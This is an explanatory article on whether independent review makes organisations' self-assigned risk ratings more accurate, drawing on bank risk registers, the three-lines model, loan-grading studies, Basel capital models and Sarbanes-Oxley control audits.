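# Does independent review make organisations' own risk ratings more accurate?

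## What a risk rating is, who reviews it and how its accuracy can be judged

A risk rating is a number, word or colour that expresses a judgement of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. Banks, hospitals, government departments and industrial firms rate their risks this way, and AI developers now publish ratings of the dangers from their own models. The people who run an activity usually rate its risks, because they know it best. But they also have reasons to give low ratings, since a high one can bring extra work, delay a project or reflect badly on a manager. Many organisations therefore ask a risk department, an auditor or an outside body to review the rating.

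Reviewers can change a rating without improving it, and for many risks no later event shows which rating was right. So whether review makes ratings more accurate is harder to answer than whether it is good practice.

### One entry in a risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks, each with a rating, an owner and the controls against it. Banks have an unusually detailed written standard for the process behind it, published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank regulators from many countries agree common rules. The current version, *Operational risk* (2026), covers losses from failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events. Examples include fraud, computer failures and mistaken payments.

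Suppose a bank's payments team is worried about sending a large payment twice. The head of the team owns the risk. In a workshop, the staff trace how a payment moves through the department and find that a clerk may submit it again when the system hangs. They first rate the inherent risk, which is the risk as it would be if the bank had no controls. On scales from 1 to 5, they give it 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact.

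Then the team lists its controls. The software rejects a payment with the same reference and amount as an earlier one, a second employee must release anything above a set sum, and a clerk reconciles the accounts every morning. The staff judge whether each control would work as designed and whether people carry it out, and then they rate the risk again. Likelihood falls to 2, and impact falls to 3 because the morning check lets the bank recall the money quickly. The new rating is the residual risk, and managers act on it. It is the only one of the two ratings that anyone can compare with experience, because nobody observes the bank without its controls.

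Many organisations multiply the two scores, which here lowers the entry's score from 16 to 6. If the bank's policy requires an action plan for any residual score above 8, the team has nothing more to do. If the staff had rated likelihood at 3, the score would have been 9 and a plan would have been required.

Multiplying risk scores is flawed because the scores are only ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) discusses this problem in a method that hospitals borrowed from engineering. A team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. If a reviewer raises severity by one point in each, the products become 256 and 216. The same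 correction can therefore move one entry much further up the list than another.

The board sees a condensed version of the entry. The Basel Committee wants board reports to cover breaches of the bank's limits, key and emerging risks and significant recent losses, and to stay "manageable in scope and volume". A risk with a residual score of 6 will probably reach the directors as part of a total or as a coloured square, without the workshop's reasoning, so anyone who wants to question that reasoning has to do so at a lower level of the organisation.

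### The three lines

Banks and many other organisations divide the work among three groups. The first line is the people who run an activity, the second is the risk and compliance staff who oversee them, and the third is internal audit. Nobody knows where this model came from, according to the compliance consultant Donna Turner (2022) in *Three lines of defence*. The United Kingdom's financial regulator noted in 2003 that a number of firms already used it, and the Institute of Internal Auditors formalised it in a 2013 position paper. By then, regulators had adopted it in response to the financial crisis. *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) recounts that they blamed boards and senior managers for ignoring the risks in their own strategies, and recommended the model as part of the remedy.

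Under the Basel guidance, the first line rates its risks and maintains the controls. The second line forms "an independent view" of the important risks and of how well the main controls work, and it must be able to show evidence that it challenged the first line. Internal audit reviews how both do their jobs, including whether the second line is independent enough.

Second-line review may not be fully independent. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has since revised the scheme, dropping "defence" from its name, and now treats second-line staff as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors, by contrast, answer to the board, make no management decisions and decline to vouch for activities they recently ran.

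*Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions* reports that British firms share no single understanding of the model, and that the first line can itself contain several lines, with labels such as 1a and 1b. Turner has also come across lines 1.5 and 2b. A statement that the second line reviewed a rating may therefore mean that the reviewer was a specialist from a separate team or a close colleague of the person who made the rating.

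### Challenge, re-rating and verification

Reviewers can do three different things with a rating. In a challenge, the reviewer reads the self-rating and the reasons for it and asks questions. This depends on detailed self-assessments, and the Basel Committee wants enough detail for "an independent reviewer to determine how the bank reached its ratings". Challenge is good at catching contradictions. *Challenging Assessment Scores*, a passage from the textbook *Mastering Risk Management*, gives the example that managers with an unfinished plan to improve a control cannot also believe that the control is highly effective. The passage also recommends comparing scores with control tests, audit results, losses and near misses. A challenger cannot easily catch a coherent account based on a false fact. For example, if the payments team writes that a second employee releases every large payment, the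 reviewer cannot tell from that statement alone whether it is true.

Re-rating means that the reviewer rates the same risk afresh. Comparing the two ratings shows where the reviewer and the risk's owner disagree, and comparing many pairs shows patterns, such as a department that always rates its risks lower than the reviewer does. The comparison does not show which rating is right. It is also of little use if the reviewer has already seen the owner's rating, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just read.

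Verification checks the facts behind the rating. An auditor might pull sixty large payments from the past quarter and check who entered and released each one. If the same login did both for nine of them, the control is weaker than the register suggests, however well the owner argued. US bank examiners' guidance on computer operations, *Control Self-Assessments*, tells auditors to review the self-assessments "for quality and accuracy" and warns that they do not replace a sound audit programme. Verification is the most expensive kind of review, and it also covers the least. It works for controls that leave records but helps little in estimating the likelihood of an event that has never occurred.

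Any of these reviews can also miss a risk that is not in the register at all, unless someone goes looking for it.

### What it means for a rating to be accurate

Accuracy is how closely ratings match the true risk. Nobody can observe the true risk, so the practical way to judge ratings is to compare them with what later happens. The same ratings can do well on this test in some respects but not others.

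A rater is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the rater's probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the risks given a 10% chance should happen. A rater ranks risks well if the events they thought more likely happen more often than those they thought less likely. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, depends on both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

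Suppose a register lists ten risks, two of which happen during the year. Rater A gives every risk a 20% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. The squared errors are 0.64 for each of the two events and 0.04 for each of the eight non-events, so the score is 1.60 divided by 10, or 0.16. Rater B gives 2% to the two risks that happen and 1% to the others. B ranks the risks perfectly but rates them far too low, and scores 0.19. Rater C gives 50% to four risks, including both that happen, and 0% to the other six. These ratings are well calibrated and informative, and they score 0.10. A manager with one repair crew might still prefer B's list to A's, but B's list would be dangerous under a policy that requires action on risks rated above a set limit.

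Few registers contain percentages, but some define their scores by frequency. On the probability scale in the study by Shebl and colleagues, a 5 meant one occurrence every six months and a 9 meant one every three or four days. Scores like these can be checked for calibration. Ratings such as "medium", with no defined frequency, can at most be tested for whether they rank risks in the right order, and the result is hard to interpret if two raters understand the word differently.

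Agreement between raters is a third property. People often mistake it for accuracy, but raters who learned from the same manual can agree closely on ratings that are wrong. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked people who inspected English hospitals to rate the same ten short descriptions of services, taken from inspection reports, on a four-point scale. This design measures how far inspectors would give the same service the same rating, but not whether the ratings were right, because the descriptions are not linked to any later outcome.

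### What a second rater does to the error

Errors in ratings come in two kinds. Bias runs in one direction, such as rating risks too low. Noise is scatter with no common direction. If the error is squared and averaged over many ratings, the two add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. Suppose that an owner rates risks on a five-point scale, on average one point too low, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The owner's error is (−1)² + 0.8² = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. (The sum treats the steps of the scale as equal, which real scales do not guarantee. It shows how the errors combine and is no estimate for any actual register.)

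If an unbiased reviewer with the same scatter re-rates the risks and the two people settle on the average, the bias halves to −0.5, which contributes 0.25. The noise falls less if they tend to make the same mistakes. The variance of the average is 0.64 × (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between their noise. If they err independently, r is 0 and the variance drops to 0.32. If r is 0.8, because they read the same documents and talked to the same staff, it drops only to 0.58. In the last row of the table, the reviewer has also taken on half of the owner's bias.

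| Rating in use | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Average with unbiased reviewer, independent noise | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Average with unbiased reviewer, noise correlated at 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Average with reviewer of bias −0.5, noise correlated at 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

Even the least effective of these reviews removes some of the error, but less than a third of it, compared with about two thirds for the best. The unbiased reviewer's own rating has an error of 0.64, so when the owner and reviewer share the same noise, replacing the owner's rating would be more accurate than averaging the two. Adding reviewers does not remove a bias they have in common. Using ten colleagues who all rate one point too low would reduce the scatter, but the error would stay above 1.

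Colleagues can develop a shared bias through pay and culture. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts in customers' names without their knowledge, and the bank eventually dismissed more than 5,300 people. According to Turner, managers, risk and compliance staff and internal audit all failed to stop it. An investigation for the board blamed the sales culture, the autonomy of the division's leaders and an unwillingness to question a profitable sales model. The case makes a high correlation between the lines believable, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, since nobody writes up the banks where the second line objected successfully.

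Reviewers also make errors. In an experiment reported in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to call a defect a material weakness, the most serious class, when it lay in the "tone at the top" than when it lay in a specific process. Reluctance to criticise senior people and the difficulty of proving a bad tone could both explain this. Mascha and Miller (2010) found the opposite error in *The effects of task complexity and skill on over/under-estimation of internal control*. Skilled participants became more accurate as they repeated complex assessments, but both skilled and unskilled participants increasingly overstated the risk when they repeated simple ones. A risk officer who works through hundreds of routine register entries is arguably doing something closer to the simple task.

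### Why quiet years settle little

Suppose the owner of a risk puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, the reviewer puts it at 1%, and ten years pass without one. This outcome was likely under either estimate. Its probability is 0.999 to the tenth power, or 0.990, if the owner is right, and 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904, if the reviewer is right. A director who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now favour the owner's by only 52 to 48. It would take about 250 years without a disaster to bring those odds to ten to one.

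One disaster would shift the odds by roughly that much in the reviewer's favour, but the rating is meant to help prevent one. The alternative is to pool many similar risks. With a hundred comparable and independent sites over the same ten years, the owner's rate implies about one disaster and the reviewer's about ten, so having no disasters would almost rule out the reviewer's rate. Bank loans come close to this, because a bank makes thousands of them and learns which borrowers default. Most entries in a risk register have too few comparable cases for this.

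Organisations can also count smaller, more common events, such as near misses and failed controls. That requires someone to record them and someone to argue that they predict the large event. The Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) surveyed 60 of the most important banks and found that only a few collected and analysed all their operational events, including near misses.

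Outcomes can be a misleading test of a rating's accuracy even when there are many of them. A high rating may prompt a repair that prevents the event, which makes the rating look like a false alarm.

### Studies that compare ratings with what auditors and staff later found

There is little direct research on second-line review of risk registers. Few studies compare self-ratings of controls with later losses or audit findings, and even fewer track whether a rating became more accurate after review. Research on related questions is easier to find. Peters, Parker and colleagues (2019), in *Control Self-Assessment and Costs of Compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*, studied how self-assessment relates to what companies spend on complying with an American law on financial controls. *The use of risk registers by project managers* reports interviews with ten project managers, most of whom thought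 registers essential, which is evidence that registers are used and valued.

The Basel Committee's 2014 survey gives some idea of how common review was. Fewer than half of the 60 banks ran risk and control self-assessments across the whole bank. The Committee listed review and challenge by the second line among the "noteworthy practices", which suggests that many banks did not do it. It also doubted that a seat on an approval committee gave risk staff enough opportunity for challenge. Only one bank reported using its loss data to check whether its self-assessments had rated a risk or control wrongly. Current Basel guidance recommends this sort of comparison. The banks rated themselves in the survey by answering 180 questions, and nobody checked the answers on site. Most claimed full compliance with the three lines, but their written comments showed a wide range of practice.

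The hospital study by Shebl and colleagues comes closer to a test of self-ratings, though not of review. Two teams of staff at large English teaching hospitals listed and scored what could go wrong with two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Twenty-two reports were relevant. Nine described failures that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database. For the failures that matched, the teams' severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with those of the staff who had reported the incidents. The teams generally scored higher, so people who rate the risks of their own work do not always rate them too low. The incident reports are a weak benchmark because there were few incidents and the database holds only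 what staff chose to report, so a low count may mean that failures went unreported.

The same researchers sent the finished analysis to 56 professionals who had not taken part. This was a small-scale challenge to the teams' work, and only three people replied. One of them disagreed with some of the scores and named important failures that the teams had overlooked, including missed allergy checks and missing records of a patient's weight and age.

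*A comparison of finance officer and auditor assessments of municipal internal control* (Elder, Kattelus and Ward, 1995) is the closest study to a direct comparison of owners' and reviewers' ratings. It compared finance officers' ratings of the financial controls in a sample of Michigan municipalities with ratings by auditors at a regional accounting firm. The finance officers rated their controls more favourably on average. The researchers measured the quality of the controls by the number of audit adjustments (corrections that auditors make to the accounts), reasoning that good controls prevent errors. The auditors' ratings correlated significantly more strongly with that number than the finance officers' ratings did.

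This supports re-rating by an outsider, but the auditors themselves produce the adjustments. An auditor who thinks a town's controls are weak has reason to test more transactions, and will then find more to correct. Making many corrections will also lower an auditor's opinion of the controls. Either effect would raise the correlation between auditors' ratings and adjustments, even if the auditors had no better insight into the risk. The correlation also tests only how the towns are ranked, so it cannot show whose ratings were at the right level. Finally, Elder and colleagues compared two separate ratings and did not examine whether a finance officer's rating changes after an auditor questions it.

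## Bank loan grades checked by a second person

Banks learn within a year or two which borrowers stopped paying, so researchers can test whether loan grades checked by a second person predicted default better than unchecked ones. Defaults are also a fairer benchmark than the audit adjustments in the Michigan study, because those adjustments depend partly on how hard the auditor looks.

### How a loan officer grades a business

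*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) describes how six small and medium-sized Swiss banks grade clients using a shared rating model. The model turns a client's accounts, age and repayment history into a score between 0 and 1. The loan officer then answers seven questions about the quality of the management and the outlook for the business and its industry, mostly by ticking "below average", "average" or "above average". The software combines the score and the answers into a grade from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). The answers make no difference if the accounts are weak, but if the accounts are strong, they decide which of several neighbouring grades the client gets.

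The officer can also override the result by any number of steps, up or down. An override requires a written reason, but the banks accept reasons as vague as "bank-specific reasons". Officers overrode 18% of the grades.

For some clients the officer's grade is final. For others it is a proposal that a credit officer can challenge. The credit officer reads the whole file and makes the final decision to accept or change the grade.

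Loan officers' pay and promotion depend partly on how much they lend, and a better grade lets them offer borrowers better terms. Credit officers gain nothing from more lending, and their evaluations may suffer if loans go bad.

### What officers propose when they know someone will check

Brown and colleagues analysed 10,568 grades that 580 loan officers gave to 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013. A second person had to approve 8,188 of the grades. This requirement depended on the officer's rank and on how much money the bank had at stake, so officers could tell beforehand whether anyone would check their work. To measure the officer's own contribution, the researchers compared each proposed grade with the one the model would have produced if the officer had ticked "average" throughout and made no override.

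| Average, in grade steps | Credit officer must approve | Loan officer decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer's adjustment | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Credit officer's correction | −0.12 | none |
| Adjustment left in the final grade | +0.16 | +0.06 |

Loan officers were therefore more generous when they expected a check. After the researchers allowed for differences between clients and between officers, the gap was 0.20 steps, equivalent to raising one reviewed client in five by a full grade. The credit officers reversed a little over half of that increase. On these averages, the loan officers more than offset the expected deduction, so reviewed clients ended up with slightly better grades than they would have without review.

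Loan officers also seem to have learned to inflate grades in ways that credit officers were less likely to correct. Credit officers reversed about one upward override in six but hardly ever reacted to generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced and inexperienced loan officers inflated reviewed grades by the same total amount, but the experienced ones relied more on the answers and the inexperienced ones more on overrides. Having a grade corrected did not change what a loan officer proposed next. Credit officers were no stricter with habitual inflators than with other loan officers, although they could have identified them from the banks' records.

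The pattern resembles a model by the economist Navin Kartik, in which senders are penalised for exaggerating, but not enough to stop them. Senders inflate their reports, receivers know this and discount them, and neither side is fooled. This puts an honest sender at a disadvantage, because receivers discount an honest report as much as any other.

The evidence that review causes the inflation is weaker than one would expect from such a large sample. Three of the banks sent at least 90% of their grades for approval and two sent almost none, so the comparison is largely between banks that may also differ in pay or culture. Only one bank had many reviewed grades and many unreviewed ones. The estimated effect at that bank was 0.09 steps, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant when the researchers stopped adjusting for the officers' experience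 and gender. But experience helps to determine whose grades need approval at that bank, so the larger figure may partly reflect experience.

### Whether the corrections predict default

Two of the banks could match grades to later defaults, which gave Brown and colleagues 3,889 grades and 161 defaults. The loan officers' adjustments helped predict default. Among clients with similar accounts, each step that an officer raised a grade was associated with a default rate 1.4 percentage points lower where the officer decided alone and 1.3 points lower where a credit officer had to approve. So although officers inflated the grades they expected someone to check, they did not do so indiscriminately, and the grades ranked clients by risk about as well as when officers decided alone.

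The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to default. Clients they marked down defaulted at practically the same rate as similar clients whose grades they left alone. If the credit officers had been catching unjustified optimism, the clients they marked down should have defaulted more often. A client whom the loan officer upgraded and the credit officer marked down again was about as safe as one who kept the upgrade, so the correction discarded information the loan officer had.

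The estimate is uncertain because there were so few defaults. Its margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points per step for all clients and 3.4 points for those with weak accounts, who default most. The corrections could therefore have a modest benefit, but even at the edge of these margins they would be less informative than the loan officers' own adjustments. A lower grade can also lead to stricter terms. If those terms prevented some defaults, a justified correction would look like a mistake.

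### Reviewers who can refuse the loan

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) reported a much more favourable result for review. It covers 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank's software graded each applicant and compared the size of the loan with the value of the home. Loan officers, who were paid for volume, could approve the safer applications themselves. Riskier ones went to a risk manager on a fixed salary, who read the documents and questioned the loan officer by phone or email, but never spoke to the borrower. One risk manager refused a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed.

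In May 2009 the bank extended this review to more applications. For loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value, applicants graded 6 now needed a risk manager's approval, while those graded 5 did not. A 6 is worse than a 5 on this bank's scale, but borrowers graded 6 defaulted less often, at 2.54% against 4.36%. Default rates showed no such drop between the two grades before the change. After accounting for the general rise in risk from one grade to the next, Berg estimated that review cut defaults by more than half. Comparing the newly reviewed applications with those whose treatment stayed the same gave a similar estimate.

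Refusing applications at random would not lower the default rate among the loans that remain, so someone was sorting good risks from bad. The bank granted about a third fewer loans, relative to applications, where review applied. If *p* is the default rate without review, and the rate among granted loans falls to *p*/2, the missing third must have had a rate of 2*p*:

(2/3 × *p*/2) + (1/3 × 2*p*) = *p*

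With *p* at 5%, the granted loans would default at 2.5% and the missing ones would have defaulted at 10%. Nobody can check the second figure, because the bank never made those loans. The calculation also attributes the whole difference to the risk managers, although some customers turn down offers and some loan officers may have dropped weak cases they expected to lose.

In Berg's study, risk managers accepted or refused applications but did not alter their grades, so review improved the bank's loans without making any rating more accurate. The type of lending probably matters too. A mortgage file contains an income statement and a valuation, which a reviewer can examine from another city. Grading a small firm depends heavily on an impression of its managers, and only the loan officer has met them. Brown and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between the two studies.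 Refusing an application is also easier than correcting a grade, because the reviewer only has to recognise the worst cases, not decide whether a client deserves a 5 or a 6.

### Adjusting the inputs

A bank could try to remove the loan officer's discretion by calculating the whole grade from facts such as income and debts. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a European bank that did this for consumer loans. Its software graded applicants from 1, the best, to 24 and rejected everyone with a grade worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override the result, but they typed in the data and could change an entry and run the calculation again. They earned a fee for each loan and lost nothing if it defaulted.

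In one example, an officer applied for a €4,000 loan for a customer with €23,000 of debts. The software rejected the application because it scored 12 and the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the monthly income entered from €1,900 to €1,950 and lowered the debts entered to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, which led to another rejection, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

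The researchers had data on all 442,255 such attempts for 242,011 applications. Until the end of 2008, the cut-off was 14. Applications that first came out at 14 took an average of 2.09 attempts, and those at 15, which just missed the cut-off, took 3.23. In January 2009 the bank moved the cut-off to 11, and the jump in attempts moved with it. Applications starting at 11 then took an average of 1.93 attempts, and those starting at 12 took 2.76.

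Default rates suggest that the repeated attempts were not just innocent corrections of typing errors. Before the change, 12.15% of loans that ended exactly at the cut-off after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, against 7.09% of those with one or two attempts. Under the stricter cut-off, the rates were 10.11% and 7.83%. Away from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no significant difference. The grade from the first attempt predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last attempts did not. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), puts the cost at 1.5 percentage points of the bank's return on equity.

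Unlike the Swiss officers, who adjusted their opinions to satisfy a person, these officers adjusted facts to satisfy a rule. The bank later checked samples of the paperwork, but its official records kept only the final attempt. The earlier attempts were stored in a single risk management system that the risk staff rarely used. Comparing the first entry with the last would have been an easy check.

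In the mortgage study, Berg tested whether similar behaviour explained the apparent benefit of review. He classified applications by the data officers first entered, before they had any reason to alter it. The estimated reduction in defaults shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so officers who altered data to avoid review accounted for little of the effect.

### Expecting a colleague to take over

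Raters can change a rating because they expect someone to check it. To isolate this effect, researchers need raters who expect a check that then does not happen. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found such a group at a multinational bank in Argentina. Its loan officers rated business borrowers every month on a scale where 1 was the safest, 2 and 3 indicated growing doubt, and 4 and 5 were for firms already in default or foreclosure. The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. Reassignment became much more likely as the three-year mark approached, and 58% of the relationships that reached month 34 ended within the next three months.

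The sample contains 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers. Other banks lent to the same firms and reported their own ratings to a public credit registry, so the researchers could test whether the officer's rating added any information to those ratings. At the end of an officer's second year with a client, it added none, and firms rated 2 were no more likely to default in the next twelve months than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, with a handover likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The ratings also became more pessimistic over that year, so the officers were disclosing bad news they had previously left out.

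The same change appeared among the officers whom the bank then left in place. No successor had looked at their clients and nobody had corrected their ratings, so expecting a check was enough to produce the change. The officers are unlikely to have simply started collecting better information, because a second rating, which a computer calculated from the firms' financial data, showed no such pattern.

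Hertzberg and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of an officer's reputation. Bad news about a client suggests that the officer lent unwisely, but reporting it shows that the officer is alert. Let *p* be the probability that a skilled officer's loan turns out sound, and *q* the probability that a skilled officer notices when one does not. For an unskilled officer, these probabilities are 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. If *p* is larger than *q*, the bad loan damages the officer's reputation more than spotting it helps, so the officer does not report it. A successor did not make the loan and can report the problem without harming their own reputation. The first officer would look both unwise and inattentive if the successor reported it, and so may prefer to report it first.

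The officers' careers fit this account. Those who downgraded a client in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. The reduction was at least twice as large when a successor exposed the problem, and there was no reduction for officers who downgraded a newly acquired client. The pattern was absent among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

So expecting a check made the Argentine officers more candid, whereas the Swiss officers became more generous. A likely reason is that the two checks differed in what the checker could find out and in the consequences for the officer. The Swiss credit officer read a file that the loan officer had written, and left most proposals unchanged. In Argentina, the successor would deal with the client directly for months or years, and a concealed problem could hurt the outgoing officer's career. This remains an interpretation,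 because the banks, countries and decades differ. A handover is also a more demanding form of re-rating than a risk department usually carries out, because the successor takes over the client.

Other studies support parts of this explanation. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini, 2015) reports a randomised trial in which members of a bank's credit committees worked harder and got more done when they expected a computer-generated score to become available. Expectation alone had this effect, though on effort and output rather than accuracy. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) examines a reform in which Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority. Internal ratings then predicted loan outcomes better, which suggests that clear personal responsibility can improve a rating without an additional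 reviewer.

Handovers also have drawbacks. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that if the important information about a client cannot be verified, the bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan. Both can then neglect it.

### Banks' own estimates under capital rules

Whole banks face a similar temptation when they report their risks to supervisors. Here the bank owns the rating and the supervisor reviews it. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel rules that took effect in the late 2000s, a bank with approved models can use its own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital it needs. For a typical corporate loan, estimating the default risk at 0.5% instead of 1% lowers the capital requirement by about a quarter.

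Plosser and Santos tested whether banks shade their risk estimates in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Because the banks were rating the same borrower, differences in the borrower's quality could not explain differences in their estimates. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates. This is good evidence that incentives influenced the estimates, but it does not show which banks' estimates were more accurate.

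*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared German banks' risk estimates with actual defaults. The banks moved their loan portfolios to new rules in stages, so the study could compare loans under the old and new systems. The estimates used for the new rules came from models that supervisors had approved, but they were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so their lending staff apparently recognised a risk that the official estimates left out.

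Supervisors also compare banks with one another. In a 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same governments, companies and other banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky each one was. For the most extreme banks, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, now runs similar comparisons regularly.

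Benchmarking is an easy way to find a bank whose estimates are far below everyone else's, but it cannot detect a bias that all the banks share. Such a bias could arise because every bank that uses its own models gains from a lower estimate. Detecting it requires comparing the estimates with actual defaults, and the large companies and governments in the 2013 exercise rarely default.

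## Companies' ratings of their own financial controls, with and without an auditor

American law requires auditors to examine some companies' ratings of their own financial controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. Other companies are exempt, so researchers can compare the two groups. Supervisors can ask many banks to rate the same borrower, but they cannot ask many companies to rate the same controls, because each company has its own.

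Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, describes the law's main requirements in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Under Section 404(a), the managers of every public company must state each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. Under Section 404(b), the company's auditor must examine the managers' assessment and publish an opinion on it, a process known as attestation. Smaller companies and many recently listed ones are exempt from attestation.

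### Three grades of defect

Managers look for defects in the controls and grade each one by severity. The least severe grade is a control deficiency, which AuditBoard, a compliance software company, defines as a control that does not allow staff to prevent or correct errors in the accounts in good time. For the next grade, a significant deficiency, the 2004 auditing standard required more than a remote likelihood that a "more than inconsequential" error would get through, as quoted in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005). For a material weakness, the most severe grade, the error had to be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. A revised standard in 2007 changed the likelihood required for a material weakness to a "reasonable possibility".

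Suppose an error of $5 million would be material for a manufacturer. If a clerk sometimes skips the monthly check of travel expenses, where mistakes could reach a few thousand dollars, that is a deficiency. If nobody reviews the estimate of future warranty costs, which could be wrong by $2 million, that is probably a significant deficiency. If nobody in the finance department understands the rules for recording revenue from long contracts, where an error could reach $20 million, that is a material weakness. It is a material weakness even if this year's accounts are correct, because the grade depends on the error that could occur. A manager who wants a less serious grade can argue that another control would catch the error.

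Managers cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Investors therefore see something close to a pass or fail, and the result depends heavily on whether a defect counts as significant or material.

Managers assess the controls first. At a company that needs attestation, the auditor then tests the controls and reaches a separate opinion, which combines re-rating with verification. Exempt companies still get some outside review, because their auditors must understand the relevant controls to check the accounts. These auditors must also tell managers and the board's audit committee in writing about any significant deficiency or material weakness they find. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, sets out these duties in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Comparing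 the two groups therefore measures the effect of a full test and a published opinion relative to a more limited, private review.

### Who finds the defects

Published reports do not usually show whether the managers or the auditor found a weakness. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) examined this using audit firms' records. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the unrepaired defects, usually by testing controls. Companies also tended to rate defects as less severe than their auditors did.

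This is strong evidence for attestation, since an exempt company's auditor does far less control testing. But the figure leaves out defects that staff found and repaired earlier in the year, so it probably understates what companies find on their own. Managers may also search less thoroughly when they know an auditor will test everything. The difference in grading doesn't show who is right, because managers may understate defects to avoid having to publish a material weakness, and auditors may overstate them to avoid blame if a defect they called minor later proves serious.

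Auditors also miss many material weaknesses. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka's *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* uses confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, to examine why auditors had reported no material weakness before a company had to correct its accounts. One important reason was that the auditors had failed to identify which controls they needed to evaluate, so they could still approve a wrong rating even if they did every test properly.

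### Looking back from corrected accounts

When a company finds a serious error in its published accounts, it issues a restatement. If weak controls allowed the error, the managers should have reported a material weakness for that period. Researchers can therefore check the original report to see whether they did.

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts and that they could identify as having had weak controls at the time of the misstatement. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at that time, and the share fell over time. The others had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. A 2023 study cited by GAO found that 34% of companies that later restated their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls in the period of the misstatement or the year before.

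Attestation may catch more than a third of all material weaknesses, even though these figures are low. Restatements are more likely where review has failed, because a company that discovers a weakness early can repair it before it causes an error. In an invented example, 100 companies have material weaknesses and their auditors find 60 of them. Most of the 60 make repairs, and only 6 later restate their accounts. Of the 40 whose weaknesses nobody found, 20 restate. Only 6 of the 26 restating companies, or 23%, gave a warning, although the auditors caught 60% of the weaknesses. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

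Hindsight is a further difficulty, because the 2007 auditing standard lists the restatement of a material error as a sign of a material weakness. After a restatement, it is hard to argue that the company's controls were sound, though some weaknesses may have been difficult to recognise when the company rated its controls.

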